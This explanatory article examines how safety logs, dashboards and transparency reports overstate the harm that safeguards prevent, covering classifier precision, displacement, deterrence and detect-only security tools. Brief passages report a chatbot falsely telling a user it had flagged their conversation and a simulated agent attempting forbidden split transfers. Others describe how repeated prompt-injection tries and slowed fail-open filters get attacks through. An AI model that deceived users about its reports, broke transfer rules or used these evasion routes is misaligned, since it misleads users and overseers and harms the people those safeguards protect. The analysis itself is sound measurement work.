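# How safety logs and reports overstate what safeguards prevented

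## From an attempted misuse to a number in a report

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and corporate computer systems try to prevent harmful use with message filters, refusals, on-screen warnings, bans and human reviewers. A *safeguard* is any such measure meant to stop misuse or harm. Safeguards produce records automatically, and companies use these to build dashboards and public reports. The records, dashboards and reports together make up *safety telemetry*. A typical example is *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the enforcement page of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. It lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025.

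People often read a figure like 1.45 million as a measure of harm prevented. Whether they are right depends on what happened between a user's first attempt and the number in the report.

### Detection, warning, block and prevention

Suppose a sixteen-year-old boy tries to buy beer at a corner shop. This is an *attempt*, which is one try at a harmful or forbidden act, whether or not anyone notices it. If the cashier thinks he looks too young, that is a *detection*, which happens when a person or a system marks an event as suspect. A detection doesn't always lead to action, and the cashier may still sell him the beer without comment. If the cashier tells him he is too young but sells him the beer anyway, the remark is a *warning*, a message that leaves the person free to continue. If the cashier refuses the sale, that is a *block*, which means the safeguard stops this particular request, message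 or action.

A safeguard achieves *prevention* only when a harm that would have happened without it does not happen. The boy may buy the same beer at the petrol station across the road and get drunk anyway. This is *displacement*, where a stopped user reaches the same end by another route, and the shop has blocked a sale without preventing the harm. He may instead give up and go home. Or the customer may have been a young-looking thirty-year-old without identification, in which case there was no harm to prevent. If the shop keeps a book of refused sales, the entry is the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the safeguard, which the book doesn't record. Prevention can also leave no entry at all, as when a boy reads the sign on the door and never comes in.

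### One request to a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a program that steals the passwords saved in other people's browsers. The company stores the request among millions of ordinary conversations, and nothing marks it as an attempted misuse until a person or an automated system flags it. Under the rules for consumer accounts in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic ordinarily removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If an automated system has flagged the conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. The company can therefore still have records of the attempts it noticed long after it has deleted the ones it missed.

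*Classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as "malware" or "harmless", do most of the detection. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once during a conversation, each tuned to one type of violation (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). For the password thief, the record would show a high score for malware but not what the user wanted the program for, since a student of computer security and a thief can type the same sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A log of flags also leaves out the requests that the classifiers did not flag.

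The messages a user sees can differ from what the company records. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the long conversations of a ChatGPT user named Brooks who had fallen into delusions. Adler found that the chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). A chatbot generates a claim that it filed a report the same way it generates any other text, so a matching log entry may not exist.

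After a real flag, the company can respond in several ways. Anthropic can add hidden instructions that steer Claude's reply away from the harmful part, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. It can also warn the account holder. OpenAI's warnings, as OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes them, inform users about potential violations and their consequences. The log entry for a warning can show that the message was sent, but not whether the user read it, was scared by it or dismissed it. A block leaves firmer evidence, because the company can be sure that this request got no answer. The user may still split the request into innocent-looking pieces, open a second account or go to a rival's chatbot, where any trace would be on the rival's servers. Steering is hard to classify because the user does get a reply, only a tamer one, and the company has to decide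 whether that counts as a block.

Human reviewers then check some of the flagged conversations. At OpenAI, they look at the surrounding exchange and the account's behaviour over time, and may dismiss the flag, lower its priority, escalate it, or find that the user broke the rules. Their judgements are added to the record, but cover only the material that reaches them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years discussing moderation with six online services, including Facebook and YouTube. Its *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) notes that moderators usually see only what classifiers have flagged or users have reported. User reports are even less likely to reveal misuse of chatbots, because the only person who reads a private chat is often the one attempting the misuse.

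Flagged conversations also wait in a queue for moderators to review. Ofcom doubts that moderators could ever clear it in a meaningful sense, because the flags in which a classifier has high confidence are followed by a larger pool of doubtful ones, and then by a still larger pool. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats is very small, has millions of messages to search and is falling behind. A flag without a verdict may mean that the conversation was harmless or that nobody has opened it yet.

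If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, and it may ban the same user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The record now includes a ban and perhaps an appeal, but it counts accounts, and one person can have several. OpenAI also refers a few cases to outside organizations. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It did this more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It reports suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026. Both totals count what OpenAI sent, and any record of what the recipients did with it would be in their own files.

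If harm does occur, it usually happens where the company cannot see it. In an unusually clear case described by Anthropic, a skilled user was building tools to collect leaked passwords for internet-connected security cameras and to force a way into the cameras. The company identified the activity and banned the account, so every earlier stage of the chain had worked. Anthropic still wrote "we don't know" about whether the user went on to succeed.

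Companies then apply counting rules to turn these records into a published total. When Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post. The same post on Instagram counts as one. Meta's *Content actioned* sets out these rules and explains that the total excludes posts and accounts that the company blocks as they are created. Including them would raise the figures for spam and fake accounts, likely by millions a day. Two companies with the same safeguards and users could therefore publish very different numbers if they counted differently.

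### Precision, recall and prevalence

Three fractions describe how well detection works and how much there is to detect:

- *Precision* = flagged items that truly break the rules ÷ all flagged items
- *Recall* = flagged items that truly break the rules ÷ all items that break the rules
- *Prevalence* = items that break the rules ÷ all items

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. Social networks usually calculate prevalence from views, so a post seen a million times weighs more than one nobody opened. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls prevalence the company's most important metric and lists it beside the number of actions and the *proactive rate*, the share of content acted on that Meta found before a user reported it.

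Because dangerous conversations are rare, a classifier can have high recall but low precision. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, a prevalence of 0.01%, a classifier might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the harmless ones, or about 1,000 conversations. Recall is then 90/100, or 90%, while precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%. The log would show about 1,090 detections, more than nine in ten of them mistaken, and would not include the ten dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

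Suppose the company now lowers the score at which the classifier raises a flag. The classifier catches 97 of the 100 dangerous conversations, seven more than before, and false alarms rise to 5,000. Detections almost quintuple, to 5,097, though users behaved exactly as before. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, notes that a platform can change the volume flagged for review by moving the threshold.

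Prevalence also depends on whether the denominator is users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The company warns that such estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because at these low rates a small change in measurement greatly affects the result.

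### Operational and evaluation metrics

Precision and recall require someone to know which items truly break the rules, and a log does not contain that knowledge. On this basis, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, a former data scientist on the safety team of the design company Canva, separates two kinds of metrics in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* (January 2026). *Operational metrics* count what a system did (posts, blocks, appeals). *Evaluation metrics*, which include precision, recall and prevalence, compare the system's decisions with a separate human judgement of what was right under the platform's own rules.

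Davy gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta's systems might have become better at finding it or started removing posts that broke no rules. The number of successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were wrong, even though the total number of appeals stayed level. Nobody outside Meta can work out how many were wrong, because many people whose posts are removed never appeal, and some groups appeal more readily than others. Only a direct estimate of precision would settle it, and Meta does not publish one.

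Davy concludes more generally that counting a system's digital traces can never be enough to judge it: "Automated systems, by definition, do not believe that they make mistakes." A classifier flags a post when it has classed it as a violation, so a log of a million flags marks none of them as errors. Many classifiers also give a confidence score, but this is of limited help because it comes from the same model as the flag. To learn whether nine in ten posts with a score of 0.9 really break the rules, somebody has to read a sample of them.

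Reading samples costs money, which partly explains why counts are much more common. According to the trade body's guide, volume counts are cheap because ordinary work already produces them, with no extra reviews. Measuring error rates requires a second look at past decisions, and measuring prevalence requires careful review of a random sample of everything on the platform, nearly all of it harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find one.

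Davy compares the gap to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists estimate that figure by surveying people about whether they have been victims. Davy argues that platforms have an easier task because they can observe and sample all the activity on their own services. Platforms can use these samples to judge whether their decisions were correct, but not to find out what a blocked user did next on another service. Even a platform with perfect precision and recall would therefore not know how much misuse it had prevented.

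Davy complained that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish moderation reports, calls almost entirely for operational metrics. That complaint may now be partly out of date. Maynard writes in *What EU DSA Transparency Reporting Actually Requires* that the reports for the second half of 2025 include precision and recall indicators for automated tools.

### Who produces the figures and who relies on them

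AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on their own chatbots, and social networks publish figures on posts and accounts. The public often uses a developer's model through a *deployer*, a business that builds a product on another company's model. Anthropic advises its business customers to turn on its free extra safety filters and to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. Two companies can therefore record the same bad request, each counting it in its own way. Security teams, who protect an organisation's computers and networks, get their numbers from tools that log suspected malware and break-ins.

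The organisation that runs a safeguard nearly always writes the report on it too. According to the trade body's guide, publishing action counts is appealing because a large number of removals is a simple way to tell users and regulators that moderation is working.

Readers want different things from these reports. Users want to know whether a service is safe for them or their children. Investors want to judge a company's exposure to scandal and lawsuits. Ofcom lists users, investors and researchers among those whom greater transparency may help. The European reports are intended for regulators and civil society groups, and the first harmonised round was due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Auditors look most closely at how the figures are produced. The scope that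 Meta (2022) published for the assessment of its enforcement report covered the controls over how the company collects, transfers and aggregates its prevalence and enforcement data.

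## Why counts of detections and blocks do not measure prevention

An auditor can confirm that a company added up its blocks correctly and still have no idea whether they prevented any harm. Prevention is the difference between two quantities:

*Prevented harm* = expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with the safeguard

"Expected" harm is an average over everything that might happen, so a one-in-twenty chance that somebody loses their savings counts as 0.05 of such a loss. The company collected its log while the safeguard was running, so the log can only provide evidence about the expected harm with the safeguard. It can't show the expected harm without the safeguard, because that depends on events that did not happen and so could not be logged.

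Courts have the same difficulty with bail. A defendant detained before trial will in practice always appear in court, so nobody learns whether he would have turned up if released (an example from *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026)). Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. The judge's decision hides the outcome needed to evaluate it, and working out what would have happened in an individual case requires further assumptions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The defendants who were released are a poor substitute, because the judge presumably released them for looking safer. A chatbot's filter similarly blocks the requests that look most dangerous, so the outcomes of the requests it let through are a poor guide to what the blocked ones would have led to.

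A long period without incidents doesn't show whether a safeguard prevented anything. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, mentions that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. He argues that this record cannot refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary, because the break-in may not have happened yet. A clean record doesn't prove that a stronger password helps either. If he had used forty random characters, probably nothing would have happened, and he might have credited the password. Showing that a measure helps requires comparing people who use it with people who don't.

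Comparing people who have a safeguard with people who don't can make a useful safeguard look useless. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study might have to follow millions of users for several years to find any effect. Herley proposes that anyone who recommends a measure state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. Equal outcomes under those conditions would then count against the measure. Counts of blocked threats rarely come with such a statement. A company can present a rising count as better protection and a falling one as successful deterrence, so no count could show that its filter does nothing.

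### The proactive rate

Some platforms publish a percentage beside the count, which looks more like a measure of success. The proactive rate is

P ÷ (P + R)

where P is the number of items the platform found and acted on before any user reported them, and R is the number it acted on after a user had reported them.

Suppose people upload 100,000 posts that break the rules, and the platform removes 4,000 of them. It found 3,760 of those itself, and users reported the other 240. Its proactive rate is 3,760/4,000, or 94%, but 96,000 posts, or 96% of the total, are still up. Missed posts are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the rate would be 94% whether the platform had missed a hundred posts or ten million.

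The rate can even go up when moderation gets worse. If the same platform hid its "report" button and user reports fell by half, it would remove 3,880 posts instead of 4,000, and its proactive rate would rise to about 97%.

Meta's *Proactive rate* gives another example, in which spammers share 10 million posts that all contain the same malicious link. If Meta spots the link before any user reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, although the detection technology hasn't changed. Adding those 10 million posts to the platform above would raise the rate from 94% to more than 99.99%, and the number of posts removed from 4,000 to over 10 million.

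Counting rules also affect the figures, though perhaps less. If a user reports a Facebook page and a reviewer finds a forbidden post on it, Meta counts that post as found proactively unless someone reported the post itself. Meta also used to count an item as proactive if its systems detected it before a user reported it, even if the report came before Meta acted. It now counts such items as reactive, which made no material difference to the figures, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

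Meta acknowledges most of these limits, explaining that the proactive rate leaves out the violations it missed, how many people saw a post and how long detection took. Facebook (2021) complained that people were misconstruing the rate, which covers only the content the company removes. Publishing the rate is still defensible. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says a panel of outside experts judged the proactive rate, prevalence and the count of actions to be reasonable ways of measuring violations. The rate is also useful for measuring how much the platform relies on its users to find the content it removes. But the same panel asked for precision and recall as well, and Davy notes that Meta had still not published them more than six years later.

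### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they make it possible to follow a count all the way to the harm.

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them contain a harmful attempt, each by a different user. The filter flags 2,000 conversations, 700 of them correctly, so its precision is 35% and its recall is 70%. Of those 700 users, the company blocks 300, warns 250 and only logs the other 150. Of the blocked users, 120 reword the request and get what they wanted, 60 get it from another service and 120 give up. Of the warned users, 25 stop.

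| What happens to the attempt | Attempts | Attempts that end |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses it | 300 | 0 |
| The filter flags it and the company only logs it | 150 | 0 |
| The company warns the user, who carries on | 225 | 0 |
| The company warns the user, who stops | 25 | 25 |
| The company blocks the user, who rewords and succeeds | 120 | 0 |
| The company blocks the user, who succeeds elsewhere | 60 | 0 |
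| The company blocks the user, who gives up | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 |

Most completed attempts lead to nothing. The phishing email lands in a spam folder, or the student who asked for malware never runs it. Suppose 5% of completed attempts cause harm, and suppose for now that every attempt would have gone through without the safeguard. Then:

- Expected harm without the safeguard = 1,000 × 5% = 50
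- Expected harm with the safeguard = 855 × 5% = 42.75
- Prevented harm = 50 − 42.75 = 7.25

The company's dashboard shows "2,000 threats stopped", but the company has averted about seven harms, or one for roughly every 276 "threats". If each harm is a death or a ruined family, averting seven could still be well worth the filter's cost. But the filter cuts total harm by 14.5%, and a reader of the dashboard would probably guess a figure much closer to 100%.

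The company could not do this calculation from its own log. It might notice the 120 users who reworded, if it looked for them, but the other 180 blocked users send nothing more, whether they have given up or gone elsewhere. The company would have averted about ten harms if all 180 had given up, but about one if they had all gone elsewhere. The 5% is even harder to know and affects the result more. At 0.5% the filter averts less than one harm, and at 50% more than seventy.

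### Where the 2,000 goes wrong

False alarms cause the largest error in the example. The filter was wrong about 1,300 of the 2,000 conversations, which contained no threat to stop. Counting blocks instead of flags would help less than one might expect. If the company treats false alarms as it treats real attempts, it will also block about 557 harmless conversations, and a dashboard would show 857 blocks instead of 300. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs on Uber's AI systems and warns that the filter's allow and block rates are not estimates of its error rates.

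Repeated tries inflate the count further. Suppose each of the 120 users who reworded their requests succeeded on the fourth message, after the filter blocked the first three. A dashboard that counts blocked messages would show 540 blocks of real attempts instead of 300, and all 240 extra blocks would come from users who got what they wanted.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time at *prompt injection*, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model to make it misbehave. The figure comes from developers' own tests of major models released up to July 2025, so it may not hold for newer ones. If every try has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance over ten tries needs only about a 6.7% chance on each, since 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5. A filter that blocks about 93% of tries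 therefore lets about half of these attackers through. If they stop as soon as they succeed, a hundred of them will produce about 700 blocks and 50 successful attacks. Real tries are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some have little skill, but the most persistent attackers would still produce the most blocks.

A third error is leaving out the total number of attempts. The dashboard shows 2,000 flags but not the 1,000 attempts, or the 300 of them that the filter missed. A second company might also end 145 attempts in a month, but out of 100,000. Its safeguard would have ended 0.145% of attempts instead of 14.5%, yet the two dashboards could be identical. A company can estimate how many attempts its filter missed, but this takes separate work.

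A change in the count is also hard to interpret without a denominator, as with Meta's removals of nudity. The cause can be mundane. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a fall in actions against organised hate on Facebook to a bug, and a rise in actions against spam on Instagram to adjustments in its detection technology.

Finally, some attempts would have failed anyway. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users come to no harm in a given year although their defences are weak. They answer that an attacker who targets people en masse must profit on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that look alarming individually are therefore unprofitable at scale, with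 or without a filter.

The 5% in the worked example accounts for completed attempts that cause no harm, but not for users who would have given up before completing an attempt. If 45 of the 145 would have lost interest or got a useless answer from the chatbot anyway, the safeguard stopped only 100 attempts that would otherwise have been completed, and it averted five harms instead of seven.

### Displacement

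The 60 users who went to another service are the hardest part of the example to check, because the evidence is on that service's servers. Criminologists have studied the same problem for much longer, in questions such as whether burglars move to the next street when police patrol one.

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the British security research centre CREST, lists six ways that crime can be displaced: to a different place, time, target, method, type of crime or perpetrator. In one study, after householders marked their property to deter thieves, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose. After physical security improved at the port of Rotterdam, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. A chatbot user whose request is blocked can similarly change method by rewording the prompt, or change place by opening an account with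 a rival chatbot.

Overall, though, the research on crime is encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. They concluded that displacement usually did not occur, and that when it did, it tended to be smaller than the gain. CREST found signs of displacement more often, in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, but it counted every study that found any displacement, so the figure doesn't show how much of the crime moved. CREST also looked at the opposite effect, in which crime falls in nearby unprotected places, and found it in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it. CREST acknowledges that many of the studies had weak designs.

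We therefore can't assume that every blocked user succeeds elsewhere, or that the burglary figures apply to chatbots. A burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets and find a new buyer for the goods, while a user refused by one chatbot can paste the same sentence into another in a few seconds. Displacement will depend on whether the other service has its own safeguard and how badly the user wants the answer.

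Studies of social networks come closer to measuring prevention, and their findings are mixed. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit after it banned a large number of communities at once, and that those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average. The researchers think some of the most toxic users probably took their behaviour to other sites, although the departures look like a clear success in Reddit's own data. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) finds that Reddit's bans improved Reddit but made the places that received its users worse. On Voat, a rival site, the newcomers changed even general-interest communities that were not meant for them.

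*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that users banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr, a rival platform, as Gettr users who still had their Twitter accounts. The comparison includes only people with Gettr accounts, so it leaves out banned users who quit social media and can't show how much displacement the bans caused. The banned group was also small, at 454 accounts, and the researchers identified it by assuming that people kept the same username on both sites.

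Displacement can also be temporary. In August 2022 an internet provider cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. According to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), its users moved quickly to the messaging app Telegram, where they were sometimes more active than they had been on the forum, and they returned when the forum came back. A rival forum, Lolcow Farm, gained little. Anyone who measured only Kiwi Farms' traffic during the outage would have concluded that the takedown had worked.

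*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) provides evidence that bans can also reduce the total. This is plausible for influencers, who need an audience and may not be able to take it with them. The result is less reassuring for chatbots, because a person who wants a password stealer needs no audience. The same paper cites work finding that users of Parler, a fringe network, did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms after Amazon stopped hosting it and it went offline.

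These disagreements will be hard to resolve because researchers can seldom follow one person from site to site. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) studied talk of migration on Voat after Reddit acted against several communities. It could not match identities on the two sites, so it could not show that any particular user had moved. Private chatbot conversations are even harder to study because outsiders cannot read them.

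### Deterrence leaves no entry

All the errors so far make a safeguard look better than it is. Deterrence makes it look worse, because the logs have no record of a user who decided not to type the request.

The best measurement of this comes from Facebook, which scores each comment on how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement, and deletes comments above a certain threshold. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. A comment that scores just above it is almost the same as one that scores just below, but Facebook is much more likely to delete the first. If the two commenters then behave differently, the deletion is the likely reason. The researchers applied this method, known as *regression discontinuity*, to 412 million comments by American adults from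 the summer of 2022.

Among people with no recent violations, after a deletion Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments per person over the following week, a reduction of about half from the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. People whose comments were deleted also commented less at first, but that effect faded within a few weeks, while the fall in rule-breaking lasted. In threads with 20 comments or fewer, deleting one comment led to about 0.9 fewer later violations by everybody else. Those people couldn't see that Facebook had deleted anything, so fear of punishment can't explain the drop. More likely they had one fewer provocation to answer. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no significant effect.

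The study measured rule-breaking by what Facebook's systems caught, so a user who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same as one who had stopped making them. It also covers only Facebook, and some people may have taken their threats elsewhere. Still, the result for other people in the thread is hard to explain as evasion. The researchers also think they may have underestimated the effect, because they could compare deleting a comment only with hiding it, not with leaving it alone.

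The finding that each deletion caused fewer deletions later makes the deletion count a poor measure of how well moderation works. A platform whose users had learned to follow the rules would report fewer deletions than one whose users had not, and its safeguards might seem to be doing nothing.

Some safeguards produce no enforcement count. In November 2025, the social network X began showing the country or region from which each account appears to operate. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States, half of which X placed in another country. It compared how the two halves changed between the seven weeks before the feature appeared and the fourteen weeks after. The accounts with the wrong location cut their posts and replies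 by 13.1% relative to the others. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia. This reduction did not require X to remove any posts, so a report on its removals would not show it.

How much harm X prevented is less clear. Before the change, the mislocated accounts had posted more scams and misleading content than the others, which suggests that some of the missing posts would have done damage. But some of their owners may simply have moved abroad, and a missing post is a benefit only if it would have been harmful. Chuai and colleagues also found no significant change in how much attention each remaining post received.

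Deterrence could change the worked example considerably. Suppose the chatbot's reputation for strict filtering deters another 200 people from making harmful attempts. Without the safeguard, there would have been 1,200 attempts and 60 harms. With it there are still 42.75 harms, so the company has averted about 17 instead of seven. More than half of those 17 have no corresponding entry in its log. If half of the 200 people used a less strict chatbot instead and succeeded at the same 5% rate, the number averted would fall to about 12.

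## What security tools log and what they stop when tested

Antivirus programs, firewalls and similar tools produce counts much like those of a chatbot's filter, and people can misread them in the same way. Many of these tools have a *detect-only mode*, which vendors also call monitor, observe or shadow mode. In this mode, a tool records threats but lets them through, so it can correctly identify a thousand attacks without stopping any.

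A new security rule can wrongly block the payroll system or a nurse's access to patient records, so a careful team first runs it in detect-only mode and looks at what it would have blocked. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber does this with the filter on its AI systems. Uber first runs each new policy on a sample of real traffic in shadow mode, without affecting users. If the policy does well, Uber lets it block requests in a limited rollout, and only then makes it the active policy. Detect-only mode becomes a problem when a team leaves a tool in it and nobody reads what the tool records.

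### The attack on Ireland's health service

In March 2021 an employee of the HSE, Ireland's public health service, opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. The Irish Times published a timeline from a review the HSE commissioned from the accountancy firm PwC. On 25 March the attackers set up access to the employee's computer that would survive a restart. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools on that computer that ransomware groups often use: Cobalt Strike, which controls a computer remotely, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords.

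The software's detection was correct, but it was in monitor mode, so it did not block the attackers' commands, according to BLG (2022), a Canadian law firm that analysed the case. By 6 May the HSE had not identified an incident. On 14 May, 44 days after the detection, criminals set off ransomware that encrypted data across the health service. All of the HSE's IT systems shut down nationwide and full recovery took four months, according to a briefing by HHS, the American health department. A monthly report of "threats detected" could have listed the 31 March detection as a success.

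Blocking mode might not have prevented the attack on the HSE. BLG explains that the original intruders may have sold their access to Conti, the group behind the ransomware, which returned on 7 May and spread through the network partly through a known flaw the HSE had not patched. If the antivirus software had stopped the intruders on one computer in March, they could have tried another.

A detection can also be enough to stop an attack if somebody acts on it. Several parts of the health service saw signs of the intruders in the week before the ransomware ran. One independent hospital and the Department of Health followed up their alerts and stopped the ransomware by forcing password resets and changing their system configurations. A count of alerts would leave out these responses.

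### When a filter runs out of time

Another setting determines what happens to traffic when a tool crashes or takes too long to check it. A filter that *fails closed* blocks the traffic, while one that *fails open* lets it through unchecked to keep the service running.

Security checks on AI systems have tight time limits because the user has to wait for them to finish. Uber wants nine out of ten calls to its filter to take less than 100 milliseconds. When Pal and colleagues tested the filter on a single processor at 50 requests a second, the slowest 1% took more than about 104 milliseconds. If another company ran an equally fast filter under the same load and let through any request not checked within that time, about 43,000 requests a day would pass unchecked. An attacker who could slow the filter down would get more requests through. If the company's dashboard counted only the filter's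 verdicts, it would show none of these unchecked requests.

Failing closed can inflate the count instead. Uber's system rejects prompts above a certain length before the filter examines them. These rejections make up 2.1% of its traffic, and Uber monitors them as a separate category. A company that added them to its "blocked threats" would mostly be counting long messages, which could easily outnumber real attacks if those were rare.

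### Separating what a tool found from what it did

A well-designed log records the finding separately from the outcome. DefenseClaw, Cisco's security tool for AI systems, has fields for severity, action and mode. Severity ranges from low to critical. The action can be allow, warn, block or quarantine (isolate the suspect item). The mode shows whether the tool was enforcing its decisions, only observing, or switched off. An analyst can therefore count the critical findings the tool allowed, or exclude everything it recorded while only observing.

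People can still build a misleading dashboard from such a log. DefenseClaw keeps running totals as well as individual records. It splits total verdicts by action, mode and severity. It splits total findings by type, severity and where they occurred (a user's prompt, a model's answer or a call to another program), but not by action. A chart of findings might show 500 critical ones in a month, and a manager could not tell from it whether DefenseClaw had blocked all 500 or none.

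Even the better total doesn't cover what happens after a block. DefenseClaw gives each request an identifier that links all its records of that request, but a reworded request gets a new identifier, so the identifier doesn't connect it to the blocked original.

A record of the action also doesn't show whether it was right. Pal and colleagues warn that allow and block rates are not error rates, and that the same is true of disagreements between an active policy and a new one in shadow mode. The team can use a disagreement to find a conversation to read, but either policy could be wrong. To measure errors, Uber has a stronger AI model judge sampled conversations without seeing the filter's decision. Independent review then settles the cases where the model and the filter disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. Uber reports that in production the filter wrongly blocks less than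 1% of the time and wrongly allows less than 2% of the time.

In the same paper's tests, one change made the filter block more messages but lowered its accuracy, so a team that judged it by block count would have chosen the worse version. The researchers used about 2,000 messages whose correct treatment they already knew. Given a list of the requests that each AI system should accept, the filter blocked 95.3% of the messages it should have blocked and 3.6% of the legitimate ones. When the researchers added a list of forbidden requests, it blocked 98% of the bad messages but also 8.2% of the legitimate ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. The published rates imply that nearly two-thirds of the extra blocks were mistakes.

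Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Some of the test messages combined a proper request with an improper one, such as a hotel booking followed by an instruction to send private data to a stranger. The filter blocked 92.2% of them. Its rate of wrongly blocked messages stays at 3.6% if blocking them counts as correct, but rises to 17.1% if it counts as an error because it also stops the proper request. Blocking seems the safer choice, but a reader needs to know which rule a company used.

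### Attacks a tool cannot recognise

The US government uses EINSTEIN, formally the National Cybersecurity Protection System, to monitor traffic entering and leaving federal agencies' networks. *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that EINSTEIN was only partially meeting its objectives. The system compared traffic with patterns from known attacks, called signatures, but did not look for departures from a network's normal behaviour.

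The audit also found that EINSTEIN could not detect anomalies in certain types of traffic. The Washington Times (2016) pointed out that sophisticated attacks by foreign states, or any newly developed method, might therefore go undetected. Because EINSTEIN would not log a detection for an attack without a signature, a low count would not show that an agency was safe, and a high count would mainly show that attackers were still using methods the government already knew about.

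The homeland security secretary defended EINSTEIN but conceded that it did not stop all attacks. GAO later found that the department had improved the system in response to the auditors' recommendations, although work remained. The original criticism therefore describes EINSTEIN as it was in 2016, but the underlying problem applies to any tool that relies on signatures.

### Attempted and completed violations

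Researchers can rarely switch a safeguard off to see what would have happened without it, but they can do so in a simulation. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, put two language models in charge of payments at an imaginary bank. The rules forbade transferring more than $1,000 at once or splitting a payment to get around that limit. In one version of the simulation, the software blocked forbidden transfers, while in the other it recorded them but let them go through, as a tool in detect-only mode would.

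In one group of tasks, which required some arithmetic before the payment, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of scenarios when blocking was on. When blocking was off, it completed a forbidden transfer in 41% of scenarios.

The second figure estimates what would have happened without blocking, which an ordinary log doesn't record. With blocking on, the bank's log would show blocked transfers in 82 of every 100 scenarios. Without it, only 41 would have ended in a forbidden transfer. If these figures are accurate, the safeguard prevented at most 41 violations per 100 scenarios, and counting the scenarios with a block would double that number.

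Yu and colleagues draw a different but compatible lesson, that counting only completed violations understates how often a model tries to break the rules. A developer deciding whether to give the model access to real accounts should worry about the 82%, because the next safeguard may be weaker. A customer who wants to know how much the existing safeguard helped should look at the 41%.

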